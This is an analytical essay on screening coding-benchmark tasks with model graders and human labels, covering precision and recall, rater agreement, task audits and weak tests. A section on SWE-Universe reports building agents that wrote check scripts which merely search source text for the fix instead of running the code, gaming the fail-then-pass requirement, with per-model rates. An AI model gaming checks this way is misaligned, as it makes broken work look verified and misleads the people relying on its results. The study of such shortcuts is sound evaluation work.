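| Judges (original prompt) | Single model | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| | Three models, average score | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
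| | Three models, consensus | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Even the best setting missed 60% of the underspecified issues, and the worst missed 95%. Accuracy barely reflects these misses. Verified+ caught four times as many underspecified issues as Verified-E, but its accuracy differs by only four points, and neither setting is far above the 61.7% accuracy a grader would get by approving every issue.

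Two of the accuracy figures look wrong. A grader that approved every issue would score 61.7% on these labels. Each correct flag adds one right answer to that total and each wrong flag removes one, so any grader whose flags are right more than half the time must score above 61.7%. Gemini 3 Pro and MiniMax M2.1 both have a precision above one half, but their accuracies are 57% and 59%. The developers may have scored these two models on fewer issues or counted missing answers as errors, so the models' recall figures are less certain than those of the other graders.

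Judges with higher precision usually had lower recall. A judge that flags only the most clearly flawed issues is seldom wrong about them but misses many others. MiniMax M2.1 is the main exception, with poor scores on both.

The more capable GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught fewer underspecified issues than gpt-oss-120b, which itself caught fewer when it reasoned for longer. This may be because a capable model can infer a sensible reading of a vague issue and then grades the issue by that reading. A rater who asks whether most developers would know what to do might still consider the issue underspecified.

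The Verified-E prompt shows the judge the fix and the tests from the start, which OpenAI did not do with its human raters, and recall dropped from 0.24 to 0.10. This looks like hindsight, since a vague request is easier to understand with the solution beside it. Memorization could have the same effect on every model in the table. The SWE-rebench developers warn that SWE-bench has been public since late 2023, so later models may have been trained on its tasks. A model that has memorized the maintainers' fix may fail to flag details that are missing from the issue.

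These recall figures depend on the score at which an issue is flagged. The judges score each issue from 0 to 3, and the developers presumably flagged scores of 2 or 3, as they did for the human raters. Flagging scores of 1 as well would raise recall but discard more clear issues. The developers did not publish results for other cutoffs, so nobody outside the project can tell how good that trade-off would be.

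### What the filter leaves behind

Take 1,000 issues with OpenAI's share of underspecified ones, 383, and apply the published precision and recall.

| Filter | Caught | Wrongly discarded | Missed | Underspecified share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 383 | 38% |
| Single judge (0.76, 0.22) | 84 | 27 | 299 | 34% |
| Average of three judges (0.73, 0.31) | 119 | 44 | 264 | 32% |
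| Consensus of three judges (0.88, 0.06) | 23 | 3 | 360 | 37% |
| Verified-E prompt (0.83, 0.10) | 38 | 8 | 345 | 36% |
| Verified+ prompt (0.66, 0.40) | 153 | 79 | 230 | 30% |

Three in four of the single judge's flags are right, but it removes only 84 of the 383 underspecified issues, and a third of the issues it keeps are still underspecified. The consensus filter has the best precision of the five but hardly changes the collection.

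The last column follows from a short formula. If *s* is the share of flawed tasks before screening, *P* the precision and *R* the recall, then

flawed share after screening = *s*(1 − *R*) / (1 − *sR*/*P*)

With *s* at 0.383, a grader that never wrongly discarded a clear issue would still need a recall of 82% to bring the underspecified share down to 10%. Precision has much less effect on that share and mostly determines how many sound tasks the developer discards.

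SWE-rebench V2 nevertheless uses Verified-E, the prompt with the lowest recall of the five, on the grounds that precision is particularly important at this stage. There was some reason to avoid discarding good tasks, because by the time a task reaches the clarity filter, the pipeline has already built a working software environment for its repository and run the tests repeatedly to check that the results are stable. Building the environment succeeded for only about a fifth of the repositories tried, and of about 584,000 candidate tasks, 41,349 reached the filter.

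Still, the better recall comes with only a modest loss of clear issues. In the example, Verified+ would wrongly discard 79 of the 617 clear issues, or 13%, and catch four times as many underspecified ones as Verified-E. The filter needs only text that is available at the start, not a working environment, so developers could run it first and avoid setting up and testing tasks they will discard. A collection of 32,079 tasks, with another 120,000 derived from pull requests, would also still be large after losing some sound ones.

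### Two rules for combining judges

The published description of the pipeline does not quite match the ablation, and the difference affects what anyone can conclude about the released data. The pipeline sends each issue to gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and discards the task if any of them finds the issue inadequate (a union rule). OpenAI applied the same rule to its three human raters.

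The "consensus" row in the ablation uses the same three models but cannot be using a union rule, which flags an issue if any judge objects. Adding judges under that rule can only add flags, so recall can't fall below that of any one member. Yet the consensus had a recall of 0.06, while a single judge with the same prompt had 0.22. These figures make sense only if all three judges must object before the consensus flags an issue. If gpt-oss-120b alone found an issue too vague, the pipeline as described would discard the task, but the consensus in the ablation would keep it.

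"Consensus" could mean that all the judges must agree an issue is good to keep the task, or that all must agree it is bad to discard it. The first is a union rule, in which one objection is enough to discard a task, so each added judge raises recall but also wrongly discards more sound tasks. If objections must be unanimous, adding judges lowers recall and fewer sound tasks are wrongly discarded.

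The number of tasks removed also suggests that the pipeline uses a union rule. The clarity stage cut the collection from 41,349 tasks to 32,079, a reduction of 22%. The consensus in the ablation would flag only about 2.6% of OpenAI's labelled issues. The comparison is loose because the two collections contain different issues, and the clarity stage also removes tasks with potentially sensitive information. But an eightfold gap is hard to explain if the pipeline discarded only the tasks that all three judges objected to.

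The developers give no precision or recall for the union rule, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of its recall. With the Verified prompt, the three judges had recalls of 0.24, 0.18 and 0.10, so together they must catch at least 24% of the underspecified issues, and at most 52% if no two judges ever flagged the same one. In the consensus test, however, all three objected to 6% of the underspecified issues, and the 52% counts each of those three times. Counting them once lowers the maximum to about 40%, which is approximate because the 6% comes from a different prompt.

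A union of these judges would therefore miss between 60% and 76% of the underspecified issues. In the example of 1,000 issues, it would catch 92 to 153 underspecified ones and wrongly discard about 31 to 61 others. Between 28% and 34% of the remaining issues would be underspecified, which is better than the 37% for the consensus in the ablation but no better than a single judge with the Verified+ prompt might achieve. The actual pipeline may do worse, because it uses Verified-E, which more than halved gpt-oss-120b's recall.

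The overlap also limits how much extra judges help. If the three judges noticed vague issues independently, they would all object to only 0.4% of the underspecified ones (0.24 × 0.18 × 0.10). They actually all object to 6%, about 14 times as many. Models tend to notice the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones, so a fourth or fifth judge would probably add even less.

So the ablation doesn't establish the quality of the released tasks. The pipeline's recall is probably higher than 0.06, and its precision is probably lower than 0.88. OpenAI's labels also cover only Python projects, and the filter's prompt still describes the issues as coming from Python repositories, but 78% of the released tasks are in other languages. On the human-labelled tasks in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, clarity graders did worse outside Python.

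### The reply that the labels are too harsh

A defender of model graders can object to how misses are counted. Under the highest-score rule, a model that agrees with two raters that an issue is clear is still counted as missing a flaw if the third rater objected. At least one rater objected to about 651 of the 1,699 issues, but *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, which keeps only unanimous labels, has just 61 Python issues that all three raters called unclear. On the other 590 or so, about nine-tenths of the issues that count as underspecified, at least one rater thought the request was clear enough.

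Many developers would consider a judge that flagged exactly those 61 issues an excellent filter. Against the highest-score labels, it would have a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.09 and an F1 of 0.17, the same F1 as Verified-E. A judge can therefore have low recall on these labels and still catch every hopeless issue.

Other results suggest that the choice of label does matter. SPICE's checklist was 87.3% accurate against the majority view of the three raters and 66% accurate in the SWE-rebench V2 ablation, although the two tests used different models and different samples of issues. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* found that SPICE's recall was 78% to 100%, depending on the model, on the 18 test issues that all raters called unclear. The same checklist's recall was 34% in the ablation.

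But harsh labels cannot fully explain the misses. With a plain prompt instead of SPICE's checklist, the three models in that experiment caught only 33% to 56% of the 18 issues. They were newer than the models in the ablation, and no rater had disputed any of these cases. The sample is small, so the best result, 10 out of 18, is compatible with a true recall of about 34% to 75%. Even at 75% recall, a quarter of the undisputed cases would remain in the data.

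The grader in *SWE-rebench* is another reason for doubt. Only 20% of its validation issues are labeled "unclear", against 38% under the highest-score rule, so *SWE-rebench* evidently used a milder standard. The grader's recall was still no higher, at 0.26 before training and 0.20 after. But the grader is an older model and may simply be weaker than the judges in the ablation.

When all three judges had to object, recall in the ablation was 0.06, so they caught about 39 of the 651 underspecified issues. Even if all of these were among the 61 issues that every rater rejected, the judges would have missed at least 19 of the 61, allowing for rounding. Requiring all judges to object therefore lets through a good part of the worst issues, whichever label one prefers.

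The same reasoning proves nothing about a single judge. With a recall of 0.22, it caught about 143 underspecified issues, which could include all 61 undisputed ones or none of them. Calculating recall separately for each number of raters who objected would show how many of the 61 it caught. OpenAI has published the individual scores needed to do this, but *SWE-rebench V2* reports only the combined figures.

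Milder labels would also lower the judge's precision. To reach a precision of 0.76, it must have flagged about 188 issues, at most 61 of which were rejected by every rater. If only those undisputed cases counted as flawed, its precision could be no higher than 32%. A defender can use the strict labels to show that the judge's flags are usually right, or the milder ones to argue that it misses little of importance, but cannot combine the precision from the strict labels with the recall from the milder ones.

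How much the missed issues matter depends on whether the disputed ones harm training. A single objection may come from a careless rater, or from the only one who noticed that the issue can be read two ways. If it can, the reward may depend on which reading the model happens to choose, even though two raters found the issue clear.

### Flaws outside the rubric

Comparing a grader with human labels can reveal only the flaws that the raters were asked to look for. *PAIChecker* (2026) introduces a screener for a different flaw, a mismatch between an issue and the pull request linked to it. Benchmarks in the style of SWE-bench assume that the pull request exists to fix the issue, but it may also include other changes, and its tests can then require behaviour that the issue never mentions. The reference fix may also be defective.

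Of the 644 tasks that both tools screened, SPICE flagged 143 and PAIChecker flagged 281, but only 78 were flagged by both. If the tools had flagged tasks independently, the overlap would have been about 62. A developer who relied on SPICE would have kept 501 tasks, including 203 that PAIChecker flagged as misaligned. PAIChecker passed 65 tasks that SPICE flagged.

Some of this disagreement is expected because the two tools check for different things, and the counts alone do not show which verdicts are right. PAIChecker flags 44% of the tasks and may be too strict. But if even half of its 203 extra flags are correct, a fifth of the tasks that SPICE would keep have a flaw of this kind.

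## Whether the human labels are a sound standard

When a model grader approves a task that OpenAI's raters rejected, the grader or the raters may be wrong, or the task may have no clear answer. Critics count every such case as an error by the grader. Bhatia and colleagues attribute some of these cases to labeling errors, so they call SPICE's accuracy a lower bound. Both interpretations rely on the same ratings, which came from developers who often disagreed with one another.

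### How often the raters agreed

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Bhatia and colleagues calculated it for OpenAI's published ratings. They report 0.41 for test adequacy. For issue clarity, they report 0.24 in one passage and 0.21 in another. All three figures are far below 0.67, the minimum at which they would start to trust a set of labels.

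Their own labelling campaign did no better, despite careful preparation. The seven researchers each had at least three years of professional programming experience. Before labelling the 840 SWE-Gym tasks, they spent a week studying OpenAI's ratings and settling their differences in daily meetings. During the labelling, they met at least once a week to discuss conflicts. Alpha still never reached 0.67, ranging from 0.24 to 0.46 for issues and from −0.012 to 0.39 for tests.

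Some of this disagreement arose because the raters did not know the code. They agreed most about tests in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a library they had already discussed at length. They agreed least in the fourth week, when they reached SQLGlot, which they did not know well. A grader with a better grasp of the project could settle such cases. But Bhatia and colleagues also concluded that the scores are inherently subjective. Two developers can understand an issue equally well and still differ on how much a programmer should have to infer, in which case a grader has no agreed answer to find.

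Alpha can make agreement look worse than it was. In the counts from *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, all three of OpenAI's raters called the issue clear in 1,049 of the 1,699 tasks and unclear in 61, and they split on the other 589 (35%). All three approved the tests in about 660 tasks and objected to them in 321, and they split on 718 (42%). On average, two raters therefore agreed on 77% of issues and 72% of tests. Alpha is still lower for issues because it corrects for chance agreement. The raters called most issues clear, so they would have agreed about 70% of the time even if they had objected at random, at the same rate.

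### What a grader could score at best

A grader can do better than a typical rater by learning what developers usually object to. But when developers disagree about a task, the label depends partly on which three of OpenAI's 93 developers happened to see it, and the grader can't predict that.

The figures above give a rough estimate of how a human rater would score against the same labels. Raters disagreed on 23% of issues, so an alpha of 0.21 to 0.24 implies an expected disagreement of 29% to 30%. Two raters would disagree that often by chance if each objected to 18% or 19% of issues. This assumes that Bhatia and colleagues calculated alpha on keep-or-discard labels, as they did for their own ratings. But 38.3% of issues drew at least one objection and so count as underspecified under OpenAI's rule. The average rater therefore objected to just under half of the issues labelled underspecified,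 even though that rater's own objections helped to define the label.

A fairer comparison scores one rater against the harsher verdict of the other two. By the same arithmetic, that person would have a recall of 29% to 36% on issues and a precision of 49% to 58%. In the ablation for *SWE-rebench V2*, gpt-oss-120b had a recall of 24% and a precision of 75% with OpenAI's adapted rubric, and 40% and 66% with the expanded one. The model was scored against labels that combine three raters instead of two, which would probably lower a human's recall a little and raise the precision. Even so, the model with the expanded rubric seems to have done at least as well as a typical developer would have. A recall of 40% is poor for a filter, but it is weak evidence that models judge issues worse than people do.

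Model graders' misses do count against them on the 61 issues that every rater rejected. Each of OpenAI's raters caught all the ones they saw, by definition, while models with a plain prompt caught at most 10 of the 18 in the SWE-TQ exam.

### Three ways to make one label from several raters

OpenAI used the harshest of the three scores, Bhatia and colleagues used the majority, and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* kept only the tasks on which all raters agreed. The table shows the result of each rule for OpenAI's 1,699 tasks. The majority shares are estimated from alpha and given as ranges to allow for rounding. The last column shows the unanimous cases before any cleaning.

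| | Harshest score | Majority | Unanimous cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Issue clarity** | | | |
| Tasks in the exam | 1,699 | 1,699 | 1,110 |
| Share that counts as unclear | 38% | 11–15% | 5% |
| Accuracy of approving everything | 62% | 85–89% | 95% |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's average rater | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| **Test adequacy** | | | |
| Tasks in the exam | 1,699 | 1,699 | 981 |
| Share that counts as flawed | 61% | 35–41% | 33% |
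| Accuracy of approving everything | 39% | 59–65% | 67% |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's average rater | 78% | 86% | 100% |

The same developers' answers score 80%, 88% or 100% on issues, depending on the rule used to combine ratings into a label. These figures are somewhat inflated because each rater's vote is part of the label. Unanimous labels are the easiest to match because they leave out every task on which the raters disagreed, which is more than a third of the issues and two-fifths of the tests. Labels based on the harshest score are the hardest to match because a grader has to anticipate a single developer's objections.

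Accuracies from different papers therefore cannot be ranked against each other. On issue clarity, SPICE reached 87.3% and the best prompt in the *SWE-rebench V2* ablation reached 69%, but they were measured against different kinds of labels. SPICE was compared with majority labels, and approving every issue in OpenAI's collection would score 85% to 89% on those. The ablation used harshest-score labels, on which approving every issue would score 62%. The 69% is therefore a real gain, while SPICE's figure may reflect little skill. SPICE's sample took ten tasks from each project, so its share of unclear issues may differ from the whole collection's, and Bhatia and colleagues do not report that share. On test adequacy, SPICE's 68.5% is a few points better than approving everything.

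### Mistakes that every rater made

Unanimous labels can also be wrong. Two of ExLabel's developers removed tasks from SWE-TQ when the label seemed wrong or when they could not agree on the task. They removed 34 Python tasks from the clarity set, about 3% of those labeled "clear", and 148 from the test set, 22% of those whose tests all three raters had approved. In the seven other languages, which a different group of annotators had rated, the share removed from the test set was 23%.

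These tests require an exact error message that the issue never gives. OpenAI's instructions list error messages among the most common problems to look for, so three raters in a row missed something they had been told to check. The developers removed these tasks instead of relabelling them because each label comes with a written explanation that would no longer fit. If they had relabelled all 148 as over-strict, the share of flawed tests in the Python set would have been 48%, not 39%.

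However, both examples they print are debatable. In matplotlib-25859, raters called an issue clear although the code in question appears only in a screenshot, which the developers treat as an external link. But according to a footnote in OpenAI's instructions, raters were later told to assume that embedded images would be visible. The raters may therefore have followed the rules, even though a text-only model cannot see the screenshot.

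The other example is a Django task in which mistyped commands produced a raw stack trace instead of a readable error. The test expects the line "manage.py subparser foo: error: argument bar: invalid int value: 'twelve'", which the issue does not contain. Python's standard library for reading command-line arguments generates that wording, so a fix that restores the normal formatting should produce it automatically, and the test may be fair. The two developers agreed closely on what to remove (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93), but they were applying the same two patterns, so their agreement does not show that the patterns always indicate a fault.

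Shared mistakes also weaken the claim that SPICE's accuracy is a lower bound. The claim assumes that when the grader and the raters agree, they are usually right. If both accept a test that requires an exact error message no developer could guess, the grader's mistake is counted as a correct answer. SPICE's checklist for issues came from the raters' own explanations, and the *SWE-rebench* grader was trained directly on their labels, so both graders could repeat the raters' mistakes.

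### Tasks that passed the screening and failed an audit

The best evidence of mistakes in the labels comes from OpenAI itself, whose *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 benchmark tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Of all the audited tasks, 35.5% had what OpenAI called "narrow" tests, which enforced details of one implementation, and 18.8% had "wide" tests, which checked for functionality that the issue did not mention. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

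The pylint-4551 task, for example, has a narrow test. The issue is a request for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to take account of type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' fix introduced a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. A solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs, even if it solves the problem.

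The tests in sympy-18199 are too wide. The maintainers' pull request fixed three separate issues with one mathematical function, but the task includes the text of only one. Models often fixed the issue they were given and then failed tests for the other two. Both kinds of test count as over-strict here because they reject correct fixes.

About 82 tasks were flawed, which is at least 16% of the benchmark, even though three people had approved each one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had described the benchmark's error rate as "relatively low". The true share could be higher than 16%, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. But the 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 tasks, because over-strict tests can make a model fail and so are more common among the tasks that were hard for o3.

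Six reviewers will also report more faults than three, including some that are not real. If each reviewer wrongly objected to one sound task in ten, 27% of sound tasks would draw at least one objection with three reviewers and 47% with six. The second team's check should have removed many such errors, though OpenAI does not report how often the second team overruled the first.

Aggarwal and Hu tested some of these disagreements by running code. Their two graders had flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, contradicting OpenAI's raters. One is django-16667, where a very large year crashes a date field. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", but the issue never specifies a return value, and a fix that returns the user's input would also prevent the crash.

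For 108 of the flagged tasks, leading agents had submitted patches that failed the tests for the issue but broke nothing else. Aggarwal and Hu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen any test requirements that went beyond the issue. The new tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass with the reference fix. Of the 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the new ones.

More patches pass looser tests even when the original tests were fair, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither grader had flagged. When they forced the model to loosen something, 29% of the previously failed patches passed, but it left all 79 tasks unchanged when allowed to decline.

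The gap between 61% and 29% suggests that the graders were right about many tasks that the raters had approved. It does not show how many, because a patch that passes the looser tests can still be wrong in the part they no longer check. One of the two graders also rewrote the tests, so this check was not fully independent of the grades.

### Audits of SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Model agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

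Here people were harsher than models, and "not broken" was not the engineers' most common answer for any flagged task. That supports the filter's precision but does not measure its recall, since the engineers did not review the 445 tasks it had passed. Their judgments were also not fully independent of the filter, because they could read the pipeline's analysis after forming a first judgment on their own.

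Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a more thorough review by Scale AI and Reflection AI. Two model-led audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags, about two hours per task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often because the instructions did not leak the solution as the audits had claimed. The audits led to the repair or removal of 47 tasks whose tests required something the instructions did not state, but a final review of the whole set found 94 more that the audits had missed. Most of these 94 needed only a short addition.

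Dan and colleagues also checked their repairs by having an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix write a solution from the revised instructions alone. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a better standard for clarity than a score from 0 to 3, because it tests whether a developer can do the work and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the text. But it is far more expensive, and one success does not prove that every correct solution would pass.

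These audits give very different totals for the same 731 tasks. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 (66%), more than twice OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. But 247 of those had faults in the grading software or the computing environment, and another 21 had miscellaneous faults. The remaining 212 are 29% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's figure. Aggarwal and Hu's graders flagged 35% for over-strict tests alone. Audits can therefore reach similar totals when they count the same kinds of fault, though they may not flag the same tasks.

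The names of the faults are less stable. In July, OpenAI renamed its "narrow" tests "overly strict tests" and moved the "wide" ones into a category called "underspecified prompts". A task such as sympy-18199 was therefore labelled as having faulty tests in February, but would have been labelled as having a faulty description in July. Either label is reasonable, because the fault is a mismatch between the description and the tests. But most evaluations of model graders score issue clarity and test adequacy separately, so a grader that notices the mismatch but attributes it to the description when the human label attributes it to the tests, or the reverse, can be marked wrong on both.

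### Weak tests, which the labels leave out

OpenAI's rubric had no question about weak tests, so a grader could reproduce every clarity and adequacy label and still approve tasks that reward wrong fixes.

In a recent study by Yu and colleagues, stronger tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A grader that reproduced OpenAI's labels perfectly would approve all 251. UTBoost, an earlier tool that also writes additional tests, had found weak tests in only 10 tasks, so estimates of how many tasks have weak tests depend heavily on how thorough the search is. In a sample of 100 newly rejected patches, 47 contained logic errors and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

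Stronger tests can be too strict and reject valid patches. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that a patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be valid. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 where their new tests were too strict, and corrected those tests before reporting their results. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the count to 206 tasks and the share of rejected patches from 20% to 15%.

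It is not always obvious whether a test is too weak or too strict. In django-10973, the task about passing a database password to another program, the stronger test uses a password that is not text. Yu and colleagues summarise the issue as a request to start that program in a different way, and their summary does not mention such passwords. If a competent developer should have thought of them, the original test was too weak; otherwise, the stronger test is too strict. Deciding between the two requires judging what the issue implies, and OpenAI's raters disagreed on the same kind of judgment.

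Reviewers seem to miss many weak tests when they rely on reading alone. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI's engineers judged low-coverage tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the model agents did so in 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews. Dan and colleagues counted 34 tasks (4.7%) with insufficient tests. But when Yu and colleagues ran their stronger tests on 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16 percentage points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

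### Whether graders have already seen the labels

OpenAI published all its ratings in August 2024, with the raters' explanations. The training data of later models may include them, in which case those models' agreement with the labels would partly come from memorization.

No study discussed here tests for this directly, but there is good evidence that models have seen the tasks themselves. For its February audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, over 15 turns each, about what they remembered of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 reproduced the reference fix for a Django task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code changed in an Astropy task. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both the issue and the fix when given only a task's identifier.

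The claim that the ratings leaked in the same way is an inference. The ratings come in a separate download, which is probably much rarer in training data than Django's source code. But a model could infer many of the labels without that file. Every task in SWE-bench Verified passed the screening, so a model that recognises a task as part of that benchmark could infer that three raters had approved it.

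The graders' results are mixed evidence on whether the models had memorised the human ratings. Models in the *SWE-rebench V2* ablation missed 60% to 95% of the underspecified issues, and GPT-5.6 Luna, without help, missed 52 of the 56 flawed Python tests. Models that had memorised the ratings should not have missed so many. Aggarwal and Hu's more recent models did much better, and their scores are more consistent with memorisation. They caught 97% of the over-strict tasks with OpenAI's public labels but only 78% of those from SWE-bench Pro, whose repairs another group published in September 2026, probably too late for either model's training. Aggarwal and Hu instead attribute the gap to SWE-bench Pro's longer instructions, which specify more of what the tests check. Having developers rate new tasks of the original kind, written after the models' training ended, would help distinguish between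 the two explanations.

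## The case for screening tasks by running them

Developers can disagree about whether an issue is vague, but running a test on the old code shows whether it fails. Some therefore argue for screening tasks mostly by running them, and using models only to explain what the results don't make clear.

Running tasks also finds faults that a reader can't see. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran 21,099 Python tasks that the developers of three public collections had already tested, and 15% could not run or failed the checks. In 1,652 tasks, the reference fix did not pass the tests that came with it. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem with about 2,500 of the 21,300 SWE-rebench tasks. The new machines may have caused some of these failures, but a task that doesn't run on the trainer's machines is useless for training whatever the cause.

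### Scripts that must fail, then pass

The Qwen team's *SWE-Universe* is the largest collection that relies on execution. The team began with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and kept about a million that had tests and were of manageable size, most of which were linked to an issue. For each one, a model separates the test changes from the fix. A building agent then installs the project in a container, an isolated software environment, and writes a short script that reports only success or failure. The script can run the project's own tests or, if those are hard to run separately, new ones that the agent writes.

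The agent has one command that applies the reference fix and another that removes it, so it can try its script on both versions of the code. When the agent submits the script, the pipeline also runs it on both versions. If the script doesn't fail before the fix and pass after it, the agent has to revise it. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the build success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

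An agent can write a script that never runs the project's code but still fails before the fix and passes after it, as required. For a bug in a Scala project, one script only searched the source files for code that the fix adds. Such a script would reward a broken patch that contains the expected text and reject a correct patch written differently. The Qwen team therefore has a model read every script while the agent is still working. If a script searches the source text without executing the code, the attempt fails and the agent must find another way.

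To see how often agents take this shortcut, the team had nine models build environments for 320 pull requests in various languages. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, counts the scripts that told the two versions apart but were rejected by the detector.

| Building model | All successes | Genuine successes | Gap (points) | Scripts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Next-80A3 | 82.50% | 78.44% | 4.06 | 13 |
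| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.00% | 77.81% | 7.19 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.62% | 75.62% | 10.00 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.50% | 69.69% | 2.81 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.56% | 66.88% | 4.68 | 15 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.06% | 58.44% | 5.62 | 18 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 61.88% | 54.69% | 7.19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.38% | 54.06% | 5.32 | 17 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 55.62% | 48.75% | 6.87 | 22 |

Qwen-Next-80A3, which the team trained for this job, is the best builder once the detector is applied, though Claude Sonnet 4 would have come first without it. The team says its model has the smallest gap among the top performers, but Gemini 3 Pro's gap is smaller. The comparison may also favour Qwen-Next-80A3, because the team trained it on builds without such shortcuts and also uses it as the detector. It may partly have learned to write scripts that it would itself accept. The team reports no error rate for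 the detector, so outsiders can't tell how many bad scripts it misses.

In the full production run, 75.9% of builds succeeded and got past the detector, yielding 717,122 tasks. The team made another 90,571 from pull requests without a linked issue, using each pull request's title and description as the issue text. The 75.9% is well below the 94% from the held-out test, but the two figures come from different pull requests, and the 94% may include scripts that the detector would reject.

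### The quality judge

A script can run the code properly and still test something the issue doesn't require. The Qwen team found tasks with this problem in its finished collection, along with ambiguous descriptions. To look for both, it built a quality judge, a model agent that reads the description and the tests, explores the container and can consult the reference fix. The judge reached 78.72% accuracy on a human-labelled set.

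*SWE-Universe* does not report how many tasks are in that set, who labelled them, how often the labellers agreed or what share of the tasks is flawed. Without that share, readers can't tell whether 78.72% is better than the score from approving every task.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team's later paper, explains that the researchers labelled tasks themselves, judging whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Their scale has separate answers for tests that are stricter than the issue and tests that are more lenient, so unlike OpenAI's, it also covers weak tests. The paper also gives precision and recall, apparently for recognising good tasks rather than flawed ones.

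The published recalls fit 77 tasks with clear instructions and 47 with matching tests. For one version of the judge, precision and recall on test matching are both 78.72%, or 37 out of 47, the same as the accuracy given earlier. The judge would also have that accuracy if the set had 94 tasks and half of them had matching tests, so 94 may be the size of the set. Approving every task would then be only 50% accurate, which would mean the judge has real skill. The team has not confirmed this reconstruction.

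By these figures, that version approved the tests for 47 tasks, and in 10 of those tasks the tests did not match the issue. The version with the best F1, which was also given the reference fix, approved 54 tasks, 13 of them wrongly. A collection filtered this way would still contain many faulty tests. The judge did better on clarity. With worked examples in its prompt, it approved no unclear instructions and wrongly discarded 11 of the 77 clear ones. But the set may contain easy cases, since the unclear instructions the team prints are extreme. One is just the words "do-while loop", and another refers the reader to a private Slack channel.

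### Repeated runs and diagnostic codes

The *SWE-rebench V2* pipeline runs a project's whole test suite before and after the reference fix and records the result of every test. A full run can reveal breakage in code far from the bug, which a short script aimed at the issue might miss. Each task must have at least one test that goes from failing to passing, as in SWE-bench.

The pipeline also runs each task three times and drops any whose results differ between runs, because a test that fails at random gives a random reward. This removed 970 of the 33,049 tasks left after the clarity filter. Three runs catch only the more frequent random failures, since a test that fails by chance once in a hundred runs has a 97% chance of passing all three.

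These checks take more computing time than model time. The developers estimate that working out how to install 21,692 projects would cost about $1,900 in model fees at commercial prices. Building the 583,809 environments took about 26,400 machine-hours.

To find out why models fail, the developers had seven of them attempt 300 tasks, 60 in each of five languages, three times each. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 25.2% of the tasks on an average try and 32.7% within three tries. In the records of these attempts, the developers found some literal or apparently correct fixes that had failed the tests, and they turned the causes into diagnostic codes. Code A marks a clean task, and the other codes mark possible problems:

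| Code | Problem |
|---|---|
| B1 | Tests of unrelated code may fail a correct fix |
| B2 | Tests expect names that the issue does not mention |
| B3 | Essential information is behind an external link |
| B4 | The issue lacks expected behaviour or other requirements |
| B5 | The reference fix contains unrelated changes that the tests may need |
| B6 | The task needs knowledge that neither the issue nor the repository supplies |
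| B7 | Tests sit inside the files that the fix changes |

The developers did not have the resources to study every task this way, so they use a model, gpt-oss-120b, to assign the codes from the issue, the tests and the reference fix. When the issue omits names that the tests use, the developers also provide a description of the functions and classes that the tests call. Someone training a model can add this description to the issue instead of discarding the task.

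To check the codes, the developers compared clean and coded tasks in a sample of 60, matched for language and fix size. Gemini solved 34% of the clean tasks within three tries and 4% of the coded ones. The other four models solved 26% to 34% of the clean tasks and 4% to 8% of the coded ones. The sample size is uncertain because every percentage is a multiple of two, which fits groups of 50 but not 60 or 30. With 50 tasks in each group, Gemini would have solved 17 clean tasks and 2 coded ones, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

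The codes therefore identify tasks that models rarely solve, but those tasks could be hard rather than flawed. A task that needs unusual knowledge may be both hard and flawed, and matching tasks by the number of changed lines controls only roughly for difficulty. The developers also point out that when a patch fails tests of unrelated code, it has often broken something.

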